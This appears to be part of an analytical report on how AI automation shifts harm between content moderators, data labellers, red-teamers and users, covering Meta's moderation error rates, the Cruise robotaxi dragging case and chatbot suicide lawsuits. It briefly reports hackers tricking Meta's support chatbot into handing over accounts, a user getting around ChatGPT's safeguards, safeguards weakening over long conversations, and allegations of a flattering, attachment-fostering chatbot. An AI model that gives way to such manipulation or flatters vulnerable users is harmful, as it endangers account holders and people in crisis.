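In the invented example, a quarter of the platform's 1,000 moderators were seriously distressed. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) measured distress among real moderators. In their first study, they surveyed 166 moderators recruited from contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. These moderators spent an average of about three hours a day sorting potentially distressing material, and about two-thirds reviewed content involving child abuse. On standard questionnaires, 48.5% scored high enough for probable depression and 25.9% for probable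 post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). They had experienced unwanted memories of the work an average of 13 times in the previous two weeks.

The second study compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people who worked in technology support or data labelling and didn't expect to see distressing material. The two groups were similar in age, education and income. Trained interviewers also assessed everyone, because a high questionnaire score is not a diagnosis.

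| Measure | Moderators (19) | Comparison group (26) |
|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, questionnaire | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Probable depression, questionnaire | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Physical symptoms such as headaches, questionnaire | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| Hazardous drinking, questionnaire | 10.5% | 38.5% |
| Current PTSD, interview | 5.3% | 0% |
| Current mood disorder, interview | 15.8% | 0% |
| Past major depression, interview | 57.9% | 26.9% |

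Probable depression was also common in the comparison group. If moderators would otherwise work in technology support, moving 100 of them out of moderation would therefore remove about 11 cases (42 minus 31) rather than 42. This estimate is very uncertain because the groups were small, with a 95% interval from 17 extra cases to 40 fewer.

The interviews provide weaker evidence against moderation than they first seem to. Moderators were eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, but that estimate rests on three cases among moderators and none in the comparison group, and the groups no longer differed clearly three months later. Moderators also had much more severe PTSD symptoms (d = 1.50), but the interviewers rated symptoms only in people who had had an experience that qualified as trauma. That included all 19 moderators and only one person in the comparison group. The other 25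 people in that group seem to have been counted as zeros, which would produce a large gap almost automatically.

Gauthier and colleagues caution that the support staff in their comparison may be unusually distressed because they deal with frustrated customers and strict schedules. That would make moderation look safer than it is. Some of the data also come from the later part of the Covid pandemic. Nobody assessed the moderators before they took the job, so the study can't show that the work made them ill, and the researchers don't claim that it did. Microsoft paid for the research but had no part in the design or analysis.

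### Whether less exposure means less harm

Automation will help moderators only if seeing less terrible material makes them healthier. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international entertainment company, partly to check the results of their team's earlier online surveys. They found moderate to severe distress in 24% of moderators, compared with 35% in the earlier surveys. People harmed by the job may have been more likely to answer the earlier surveys, a bias that is less likely here because 80% of the company's moderators responded. The company's moderators may also have seen less distressing content, since 44% came across it less than once a month or never.

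Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. The weekly and monthly group scored about the same as those who saw it less often. But the survey asked about content that moderators themselves found distressing, and someone who is already unwell may find more content distressing.

Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between illness and hours of exposure per day. The two results are compatible, because most of their moderators saw distressing material for a few hours a day, so hours varied too little for the study to detect an effect. If exposure does cause the distress, cutting it from daily to weekly may help much more than cutting it from three hours a day to two.

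Working conditions matter as well. In both of Gauthier and colleagues' samples, moderators who thought worse of their workplace culture were more depressed, though depression can also make a workplace look worse. Spence and DeMarco asked 89 moderators who had moved from customer support how the change had affected them, and half said their wellbeing had improved.

### A resilience programme and the people who dropped out

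Employers often respond with training meant to help moderators cope. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 participants in one such programme. TaskUs, the outsourcing company that employed the moderators, also created and delivered the programme and employed all the researchers.

The surveys ran for 18 months, but the last results come from people who had been in the job for 11 to 16 months. On a scale from 10 to 50, secondary traumatic stress (distress from other people's trauma) averaged 21.1 in the first three months and 21.2 in the last results. Burnout rose slightly, while resilience and satisfaction with helping others fell slightly.

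The researchers suggest that the programme protected people, but the study had no control group, so stress might have stayed flat without the programme. TaskUs also screens applicants for traits that it thinks will help them cope, so its moderators poorly represent moderators elsewhere.

Only 131 of the 311 moderators completed the third survey. The published averages imply that the other 180 had an average stress score of about 22.3 at the second survey, compared with 20.4 for those who completed the third. The difference is small, but it suggests that the final average leaves out some of the more stressed moderators. The researchers can't tell which of the 180 had quit, ignored the survey or joined too late. They argue that denying support to a control group would be unethical, and propose comparing different programmes instead.

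### Why software still needs people to look

An automated moderator typically scores each post on how likely it is to break a rule. It learns to do this from examples that people have already labelled, including examples of torture and child abuse. When the rules change or users find new ways to disguise banned material, people have to label more examples.

The software then removes posts with very high scores, leaves up those with very low ones and sends the rest to people. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes an image of a knife at someone's neck with no visible wound. People might disagree about whether it shows torture. Moving the two cut-off scores closer together sends fewer such cases to people but leads to more mistakes, including wrongly removed posts.

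A company also needs to know how often the software is wrong, so people have to check a sample of its decisions. That sample must include posts the software left up, because users won't report every violent video it misses. When users appeal a decision, a person may have to look at the post again. Meta intends to keep people reviewing appeals when an account is at stake.

Chatbots and image generators have added another kind of work, red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system produce harmful output to find its faults. Moderators see what users post, but red-teamers may have to think up an abusive scene and get the system to produce it, which can expose them to horrific material that nobody had posted.

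Better software reduces the need for people to watch some of this material. Once it can recognise a particular beheading video, for example, it can delete every copy without another person watching. But the cases it passes on to people are likely to be harder than average. *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that, as software takes over routine labelling, human workers increasingly get the complex and sensitive material.

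### People who label the examples

Millions of people work behind AI, a disproportionate share of them in poorer countries, according to GIZ's *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), a report on data workers in Asia and Africa. Much of what outsiders know about their health comes from interviews. The human rights organisation Equidem interviewed 113 moderators and data labellers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines for *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025). They described PTSD, dependence on drugs or alcohol, and punishment for speaking out. According to Altiorem's summary of the investigation, *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, 42 of them worked for contractors of Meta, 24 for contractors of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and 17 for contractors of OpenAI. One person had lost 15 kilos in six to eight months.

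In IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* (2025), an Equidem investigator quotes a moderator in Colombia who had to get through 700 to 1,000 cases in a normal shift, at 7 to 12 seconds each. At that pace, 1,000 cases would take about two to three and a half hours, so either the shift included a lot of other work or the figures are rough.

Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Migrant data workers employed by third-party cos. for multinational tech firms* includes the companies' replies. Meta said it requires contractors to provide 24-hour on-site support from trained practitioners. OpenAI said it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims. Remotasks, a labelling platform, cited an anonymous hotline and other improvements, and ByteDance did not respond. Anthropic told AFP (2025) that its subcontractors must pay data labellers at least $16 an hour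 and follow wellbeing rules for people who handle sensitive content. Contract requirements don't show what happens in an office in Nairobi, and the 17 interviews can't establish what is normal at OpenAI's contractors.

These interviews show that harm exists but do not establish how common it is. Equidem set out to investigate abuse, and people with something to report may have been more willing to talk. Even if 100 of the 113 interviewees had PTSD, the rate among all data workers could be 5% or 50%.

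The union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 in depth for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Only 23% had health insurance through their employer, and 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they had too little training. These conditions could make any psychological harm harder to treat, but figures on pay and insurance don't measure how many people viewed disturbing material. A union's survey may also attract workers with grievances.

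Some data workers don't know what they are about to see. Qian and colleagues interviewed 23 people who design tasks for online workers and found no shared standard for warning the workers about content. Their paper opens with a composite story, based on documented risks, of a worker who accepts a job labelling emotions in text and finds messages to a suicide hotline. Moderators know what their job involves, so if automation moves the material to people who don't, the same hours of exposure might do more harm.

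### People who provoke the machine

In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that red-teaming carries a risk that moderation mostly lacks, because red-teamers help create the material. For example, to test whether a chatbot will write racist propaganda, a red-teamer may have to think and write like a white supremacist for hours. The researchers expect this to cause guilt and shame as well as fear.

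Pendse and colleagues rely largely on evidence from activities other than red-teaming. American veterans who had killed someone in war had more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for how much violence they had seen. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, people showed signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a character they knew wasn't real. The reaction was weaker but still present when they could communicate with the character only by text. These findings make harm to red-teamers plausible, but testing a chatbot is very different from killing someone in war. Pendse and colleagues also acknowledge that red-teamers in a study by Anthropic felt positive about their tasks.

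More direct evidence comes from *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), which draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. Most of the interviewees' companies offered no formal psychological support. One interviewee said that men on her team had complained about checking AI-generated pornography or left, and that managers had gradually given the work to women. By her account, the harm moved from one group of employees to another, and no machine took over the work.

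Software might eventually do much of the red-teaming. Of the 15 people in the main round of interviews, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on them, and some called the existing ones inaccurate. One interviewee said that people have to label harmful content to train automated labelling tools, and described whether such tools can protect red-teamers as a chicken-and-egg question.

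### Hours of exposure per million decisions

A count of moderators' jobs or of AI's share of reviews can't show whether people see less terrible material. A fairer measure is how long everyone involved spends looking at it for every million moderation decisions:

Hours of exposure = disturbing items that people view × seconds per item ÷ 3,600

In a hypothetical example, people review a million posts, one in ten of which is disturbing. Software then takes over 90% of the reviews. People still review the difficult cases, which contain more disturbing material and take longer to judge. They also label examples for the software and check its work.

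| Work | Items people view | Disturbing share | Seconds per item | Hours of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review before automation | 1,000,000 | 10% | 10 | 278 |
| Review after automation, including appeals | 100,000 | 40% | 15 | 167 |
| Labelling and checking after automation | 20,000 | 50% | 15 | 42 |

People now view 88% fewer items, but their total exposure falls only 25%, from 278 hours to 208. Reviewers' exposure falls by 111 hours, while exposure for the people who label and check rises by 42, a relocation ratio of about 0.38. Red-teaming would add more exposure, but how much depends on the number of AI systems a company tests rather than the number of posts it moderates.

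The work also becomes more intense. A reviewer who spends six hours a day looking at posts used to see disturbing material for 36 minutes and now sees it for 2 hours and 24 minutes. Each remaining reviewer sees four times as much of it as before, although total exposure has fallen. If illness rises steeply with daily exposure, total harm might fall by much less than 25%, or even increase.

A platform should also report total hours of exposure, because cheap software lets it check more posts. If the platform in this example made twice as many decisions, total exposure would rise to 417 hours, even though exposure per million decisions had fallen.

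The health studies of moderators don't provide these numbers. Gauthier and colleagues report hours per day, and Spence and DeMarco report how often people see distressing content, but neither relates exposure to the number of decisions or compares exposure before and after automation. Savio and colleagues could not group moderators by the severity of what they saw, because even teams assigned to milder content sometimes came across terrible material. Platforms could probably calculate hours of exposure from their records, since review software can log which posts a person opens and for how long.

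UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* claims that AI adds to moderators' burden instead of replacing them, which is hard to judge without such figures. In the invented example, AI would add to the burden on the moderators who remain, but not to the total burden.

### Moderators who lose their jobs

A moderator who loses the job stops seeing the material but doesn't necessarily recover. In the student report *Wellbeing in Crisis*, Heyworth says that more than 1,000 moderators lost their jobs at Sama, a Nairobi company to which Meta outsourced much of its moderation. Layoffs and lawsuits preceded these dismissals, so automation may not have caused them, but they still illustrate what happens to the statistics when a large group leaves at once.

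If 1,000 dismissed moderators had the same rates of illness as Gauthier and colleagues' international sample, which did not cover Kenya, about 485 would have had probable depression and about 259 probable PTSD on their last day. The employer's next staff survey would include none of them, so their cases would disappear from its results whether or not anyone had recovered.

Workers who leave the job may also lose their treatment, since the counselling that Meta says it requires is on-site. Some people will recover once they stop watching violent videos, but others may get worse because they can't afford rent or a therapist. To measure these effects, an employer or a health service would have to follow people after they leave and record their treatment as well as their symptoms.

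### Making the work safer

A company could protect moderators without replacing them by changing how they see the material. UNI Global Union's *Tech Workers Rising* calls for strict limits on time spent viewing harmful content, and for blurred or greyscale images. Facebook already lets moderators blur images or remove the colour.

Lewitzka and colleagues tested whether disturbing images come back to mind less often when people view them in greyscale or blurred. They had 309 people recruited online judge 32 images, most of them disturbing, by Facebook's rules. They randomly assigned each person to see the images in their original form, in greyscale or blurred. Everyone then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever they remembered one of the images.

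Anxiety rose and mood worsened by about the same amount in all three groups. People who saw blurred images had about 42% more intrusive memories than people who saw the originals, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 6% fewer to more than twice as many. Those who saw blurred images reported trying hard to imagine the missing details, which may have cancelled any benefit of blurring.

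In a second experiment, 365 people chose how to view the images, and 70% chose the originals. Those who chose blur or greyscale were no better protected against anxiety or low mood. But people who expect to be upset may be more likely to choose an altered image, which could hide a benefit.

Both experiments lasted one short session, and fewer than one in ten participants had any experience as a moderator. A small benefit per image might matter to someone who sees 1,000 a day. Lewitzka and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which real moderators used altered images for two weeks. Greyscale improved their positive mood and blur reduced it, but neither changed their negative mood. The participants had seen the originals first and may have expected greyscale to help. On this evidence, altering images is easy to offer but does not replace reducing the number that moderators see.

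Time limits have somewhat better support, because greater daily exposure was associated with more distress in Spence and DeMarco's survey. They can also be combined with automation. In the invented example, reviewers' exposure quadruples only if they spend all six hours on the cases the software passes on. The company could keep disturbing material to the earlier 36 minutes a day and give reviewers other work for the rest of the shift. Each million decisions would then take about 278 working days of reviewers' time instead of 69. That is about four times as many, but still 40% fewer than the 463 days the same decisions took before automation.

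## Platform records of moderation errors after automation

When software takes over moderators' decisions, moderators see fewer disturbing posts, but the software's mistakes affect users. If it makes more mistakes than people did, some of the harm has moved from moderators to users, and if it makes fewer, both groups benefit. Most of the recent evidence comes from Meta, which is automating quickly and publishes some of its error rates.

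### How much Meta has automated

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would rely less on outside contractors and more on advanced AI to enforce its rules over the next few years. By June, large language models were doing half of content review, handling requests that used to go to people, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* report. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* adds that Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

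Half of human review is much less than half of all moderation, because older automated tools already made most of the decisions. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) shows that Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other ordinary content in the EU in the first half of 2025, 81% of them automatically. TikTok's automated tools took down 91% of the 204.5 million videos it removed worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*. Meta's language models are now taking over cases that the older tools left to people. These probably include satire and new slang, which the older tools sometimes misread.

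Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and switches to the model only when it consistently does better than current methods. In one early test, AI found more than twice as much banned sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta reports a much smaller average advantage, with AI making 13% fewer mistakes than people and finding 10% more violations.

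Meta has also automated some of its customer support, which gave hackers a new way into other people's Instagram accounts. They tricked the support chatbot into giving them access. Hutchinson puts the number of accounts at about 20,000, and Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, puts it at 34,000.

### What Meta and its employees can know

Meta is well placed to compare people with its models, since it can give both the same posts. But the two averages don't show how much the result varies. Meta's announcements give separate early results for a few kinds of violation, such as sexual solicitation, but not for individual languages. Meta also has a reason to want a good result. According to the *Financial Times*, automation should save the company billions of dollars a year, though Meta denies that cost is its motive for automating.

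The employees who spoke to the *Guardian* in November 2026 gave a very different account, saying that the AI systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and that some teams had lost around half their staff. Harrison Dupré reports that one person tried to reach certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Employees know first-hand how far their teams have shrunk, but they can't work out an error rate from the mistakes they happen to see. People whose jobs are at risk may also be more willing to talk to a reporter.

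Both accounts could be accurate. If human moderators would have made 100,000 mistakes, a model that makes 13% fewer still makes 87,000, and a smaller team has less time to correct them.

Outside monitors can't settle the question either. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. But the count depends on how many users know about the group, and it is tiny compared with the 108.7 million accounts, most of them presumably fake, that Facebook closed in the EU in six months of 2025.

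### Two kinds of mistake

A moderation system can leave a harmful post up, which hurts the people who see it or whom it targets, such as someone who loses their savings to a scam. It can also remove a harmless post, which hurts the person who posted it and people who wanted to read it.

A wrongly closed account can cost someone their income. Constantin describes Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband and had nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta flagged her accounts for deletion, alleging fraud, and rejected her appeal a week later. Meta says its older tools banned all five of the accounts the *New York Times* had asked about, so these cases don't show how often the new models make mistakes.

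The threshold score for removing a post determines how many mistakes of each kind the software makes. In an invented example, 1,000 of 10,000 posts break the rules:

| Score needed for removal | Harmful posts left up | Harmless posts removed | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 400 | 20 | 420 |
| 70 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| 50 | 80 | 450 | 530 |

The software is equally good in every row. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 50 catches 320 more harmful posts but removes 430 more harmless ones.

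The example also shows why Meta's definition of "mistakes" matters. If the term covers both wrongful removals and missed violations, a company could lower its threshold from 90 to 70 and truthfully announce 29% fewer mistakes and a third more violations found, even though it was removing five times as many harmless posts. If it means only wrongful removals, as seems more likely from Meta's wording, the models reduce both kinds of error at once, which moving a threshold can't do.

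Meta made a similar trade in January 2025, before it adopted the language models. It stopped searching for less severe violations and waited for users to report them. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) credits this change with halving mistakes, while the amount of rule-breaking content stayed about the same in most areas. But Facebook took action on only 3.4 million posts for hateful content that quarter, its lowest figure since 2018, and violent content and harassment increased, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Anyone who compares Meta's records from 2024 and 2026 could easily mistake the effects of this policy for those of AI.

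### Fewer mistakes per decision, more mistakes in total

Suppose people make a million moderation decisions and get 10% of them wrong, which is 100,000 mistakes. A model with a 13% lower error rate gets 8.7% wrong. Whether users suffer fewer mistakes then depends on how many decisions it makes:

| Decisions by the model | Mistakes | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 87,000 | 13% fewer |
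| 1,150,000 | 100,050 | About the same |
| 1,500,000 | 130,500 | 31% more |
| 2,000,000 | 174,000 | 74% more |

Total mistakes rise once the number of decisions grows by more than about 15% (1/0.87 is about 1.15). Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) also acknowledges that if the company removes more content at the same accuracy, it wrongly removes more.

Growth on this scale is plausible, because Meta says the new systems can add capacity in any language as needed. But more mistakes don't always mean more harm, because some of the extra decisions catch scams or threats that would otherwise have stayed up unchecked. Leaving those posts up would not have been counted as a mistake, since nobody had made a decision about them.

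Engadget reports that Facebook's spam removals fell from 730 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 366 million in the first quarter of 2025. Even so, Meta estimated that it wrongly removed over 36.5 million items from Facebook and 16.2 million from Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or more than half a million a day in total, according to Nightingale in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*.

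### Meta's error rates during the rollout

Meta's main measure of wrongful removals is precision, the share of removals that were correct. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), people label a sample of the removed posts, and sometimes a second person checks and a third breaks ties.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the precision of removals, meaning the share that were correct, as more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives around 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram by the end of June 2026. The share of wrong removals on Instagram fell from almost 13% to about 8% while language models were taking over half of human review. This is the best public evidence that the models have not made removals less accurate overall.

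Meta's precision figure isn't conclusive, because it combines decisions by people, older tools and language models. If easy cases such as spam make up more of the removals, precision rises even if no decision gets better. A sample of removed posts also excludes harmful posts that Meta missed.

Meta tracks missed harm by estimating prevalence, or how often banned material appears. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credits to language models. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributes to world events. However, Meta had said in March, in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence in its next reports, so the new method could account for some of either change.

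The March report also describes a correlated failure, a bug that more than doubled wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025.

### How an average can hide a language

Meta's precision figure is a single global average for each platform, and so is its 13% improvement. Such an average can improve while people who speak a less common language fare worse. In another invented example, nine in ten posts are in English:

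| Language | Decisions | Human error rate | Model error rate | Human mistakes | Model mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900,000 | 10% | 8% | 90,000 | 72,000 |
| Smaller language | 100,000 | 10% | 15% | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10% | 8.7% | 100,000 | 87,000 |

Mistakes fall by 13% overall, as in Meta's tests, but speakers of the smaller language face 50% more of them. The same could happen to people who write in a dialect, and a table that breaks results down by language would not show them separately.

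The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish more detail. For each official EU language, Meta reports the share of Facebook's automated removals that it later reversed, which it calls the overturn rate. It also reports how many reviewers Facebook and Instagram have for each language. These figures are from the first half of 2025:

| Language | Automated removals later reversed | Reviewers |
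|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 24.7% | 1 |
| Italian | 23.1% | 343 |
| Spanish | 20.6% | 3,045 |
| German | 18.5% | 635 |
| Latvian | 10.2% | 3 |
| Estonian | 6.4% | 3 |
| Slovenian | 5.9% | 13 |

The overturn rate for Spanish is more than three times the rate for Estonian, which would not be the case if software simply did worse in small languages. But a low rate can mean that the software made few mistakes or that few people noticed them. Meta cautions that some reversals don't correct an error and that it doesn't reverse every error.

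The overall overturn rate for Facebook and Instagram was 4.1%, lower than the rate for any of the 24 languages on Facebook. The overall rate probably also includes items such as fake accounts, which people rarely contest. It therefore badly understates how often Facebook reversed the removal of an ordinary post.

These figures predate the main rollout of language models and include no error rates for human reviewers, so they can't show whether the new models moderate Maltese better or worse than people do. Meta says the models cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from around 80 languages before. The models may be inaccurate in some of these languages, but even a mediocre model may be an improvement for people whose language had no reviewers.

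### What appeals reveal

Facebook users in the EU appealed against 2.25 million removals in the first half of 2025, and Facebook restored 786,000 items, or 35%. The success rate varied widely by rule, at 55% for adult nudity and sexual activity, 46% for child sexual exploitation and 12% for hateful conduct. Appeals against account closures succeeded 23% of the time. The European Commission says that, across all platforms, 30% of the 165 million decisions users have appealed under the Act were reversed.

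People are more likely to appeal when they think they are right, so these percentages overstate how often platforms are wrong. The number of successful appeals, however, understates the number of mistakes. Meta later estimated that one in ten removals across its platforms worldwide was wrong. If that rate applied to Facebook's 23.8 million EU removals, about 2.4 million were wrong, and appeals corrected only about a third of them.

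EU users can also take a dispute to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe, whose *Transparency Report* (2026) covers decisions from April 2025 to March 2026, mostly about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Where the centre's staff could see the content, they disagreed with 52% of removals and 63% of decisions to leave a reported post up. These too are cases that people chose to bring, and the figures don't separate automated decisions from human ones. Still, over 2,100 of the reviewed cases were about posts left up and fewer than 600 were about removals, so a study of wrongful removals alone would miss much of what users complain about.

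### How mistakes drop out of the record

Platforms find their mistakes mainly through appeals and by checking samples. When fewer people do this work, more mistakes can go unrecorded.

Suppose a model wrongly removes 1,000 posts and 300 users appeal. Human reviewers might reverse 240 of those removals. If a similar model handles the appeals, it may repeat the original errors and reverse only 90. The overturn rate falls by more than 60%, although the number of wrongly removed posts is the same.

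Meta says that people still decide appeals over closed accounts, but Constantin describes an automated system rejecting such an appeal and reports that over 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for human review. Fewer successful appeals could also slow repairs to moderation tools, because Meta's engineers use unusual appeal results to spot tools that may be faulty. The language models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals, so if people handle fewer appeals, Meta will have fewer new examples to train the models on.

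Outside reviewers also depend on the platforms to supply the content they review. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but got the relevant content in fewer than 150. In most of the others that it has decided, it ruled for the user by default, so those rulings don't show whether the suspensions were mistakes.

The results of checking samples depend just as much on who does the checking. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the rise to better reviewer training and procedures, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples. If so, weaker checking could lower measured prevalence even when the content hasn't changed.

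Some languages have very few people to check the software's decisions. The Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati reports in *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026) that TikTok has cut its Danish-speaking moderators from 27 to 11 since 2023. In the second half of 2025, Facebook and Instagram together had two reviewers for Latvian and still only one for Maltese. If that person left, the overturn rate for Maltese could fall from the highest in the EU to one of the lowest, because no reviewer would be able to tell when the software was wrong.

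## Deaths, lawsuits and investigations

Accident investigations and lawsuits cover single events in far more detail than platform records, which cover millions of decisions. One well-documented case can prove that a failure mode exists and explain how it works. It can't show whether the system prevents more harm than it causes, or how often the failure happens, because nobody has counted the occasions when nothing went wrong.

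### The robotaxi that pulled over

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, where a driverless Cruise car hit her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) traces the software's failures. The software did not recognise that a car in the next lane was about to hit a pedestrian, and it lost track of her after that collision. By the time the Cruise car began to pull over, the software had also discarded the information that the Cruise car had probably just run over a pedestrian. It did not detect her under the car, although her legs were partly in view of a camera.

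*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) explains that pulling over after a crash is meant to make everyone safer. After most crashes it probably does, but a human driver who had just run someone over would usually know it and stay put. Although drivers who flee sometimes drag people, dragging someone as part of a safety manoeuvre is a new failure mode. Cruise could have prevented the dragging by requiring any car that hit a pedestrian to wait for a remote worker's approval before moving.

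Cruise also failed to volunteer information about the dragging to regulators. Its remote assistance contractors seem to have known about it almost immediately, but its crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning. Investigators hired by Cruise blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, among other things. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

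A crash count records all this as one injury crash that a human driver started. The incomplete account raises concerns about robotaxi statistics in general, because research such as the IIHS study relies on companies' descriptions of their own crashes.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that his family sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August for wrongful death, design defects and failure to warn of the chatbot's dangers. They accuse the company of releasing GPT-4o, the model he used, despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter.

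OpenAI denies responsibility. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, OpenAI's lawyers argued that ChatGPT had directed Raine to sources of support more than 100 times, and that he broke the terms of use and disguised his intentions to get around the safeguards. This defence places responsibility on the user, much as a moral crumple zone places it on an operator. Its fairness depends on how easily a distressed teenager could get around the safeguards and what OpenAI knew about their weaknesses.

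Both sides could be right about the messages, since a chatbot can suggest a helpline 100 times and still give dangerous replies in between. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer, which could produce this pattern. A simulated crisis that tests only one reply would miss this decline. OpenAI also says its filters sometimes underestimate how serious a message is.

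In early 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated the case with about a dozen others so that one court can handle their shared evidence and legal questions. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, and National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts 12. Some plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions. In October 2026 lawyers filed four more suits that they expect to join the proceeding. Raine's case appears not to have reached trial by then.

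### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer was 14 when he died by suicide in Florida in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the platform's maker, Character Technologies, its founders and Google. She alleged that the chatbots had drawn her son into an intense and sexualised relationship, and that the company had designed them to keep children attached without protecting those in danger.

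The company said it took users' safety seriously, and argued in court that the right to free speech covered the chatbots' output. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the case continue. The case ended in a mediated settlement, mentioned in NewsRadio WFLA's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026), so no jury decided whether the chatbots contributed to his death.

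Garcia alleged that the relationship with the chatbot itself caused the harm, which is different from a safeguard wearing off. Kirk and colleagues' trial supports part of her account, since warmer chatbots made adults more attached. The trial can't show that attachment leads to suicide, and it did not include children.

### How many users would die anyway

ChatGPT has so many users that a large number would die by suicide even if it had no effect on anyone. Altman said in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people used it every week, as Rocha (2026), in *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas*, reports. The global suicide rate in 2021 was 8.9 per 100,000 people, according to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). At that rate:

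1,200,000,000 × 8.9 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 107,000 deaths a year

That is about 290 a day. Many of these people would have used ChatGPT in the last week of their lives simply because they used it every week, and some would have told it how they felt.

The estimate is rough because ChatGPT's users may not be representative of the world's population. They include few young children, for instance, and may differ in age, income and health. At half the global rate, about 53,000 users would die each year, and at twice the rate, about 214,000. At any of these rates, a few dozen lawsuits can't show whether more or fewer people died than would have without the chatbot.

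If ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' suicide risk by 1%, the number of deaths each year would rise or fall by about 1,070. That change would not be visible in global totals, which rose from 703,000 suicides in 2019 to 727,000 in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

Even if chatbots do raise the risk, most deaths among their users could have other causes. If using a chatbot multiplies the risk by k, and it prevents no deaths, the share of users' deaths that it causes is:

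(k − 1) ÷ k

With k at 1.01, the share is about 1%, and it passes one half only when k is above 2. Civil courts generally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so a family can't win on an average effect this small. A chat log can be much stronger evidence because it records what the chatbot wrote to the person and how they answered, but it can't show whether the person would have lived without those replies.

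### OpenAI's estimate of users at risk

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If the share has stayed the same, that would be 1.8 million people a week among 1.2 billion users.

The 0.15% figure could be much too high or much too low. OpenAI notes that when cases are this rare, a system that detects most of them will also flag people who aren't at risk. If it wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, false alarms would make up two-thirds of the 0.15%. The figure also leaves out people who hide their intentions or never mention them.

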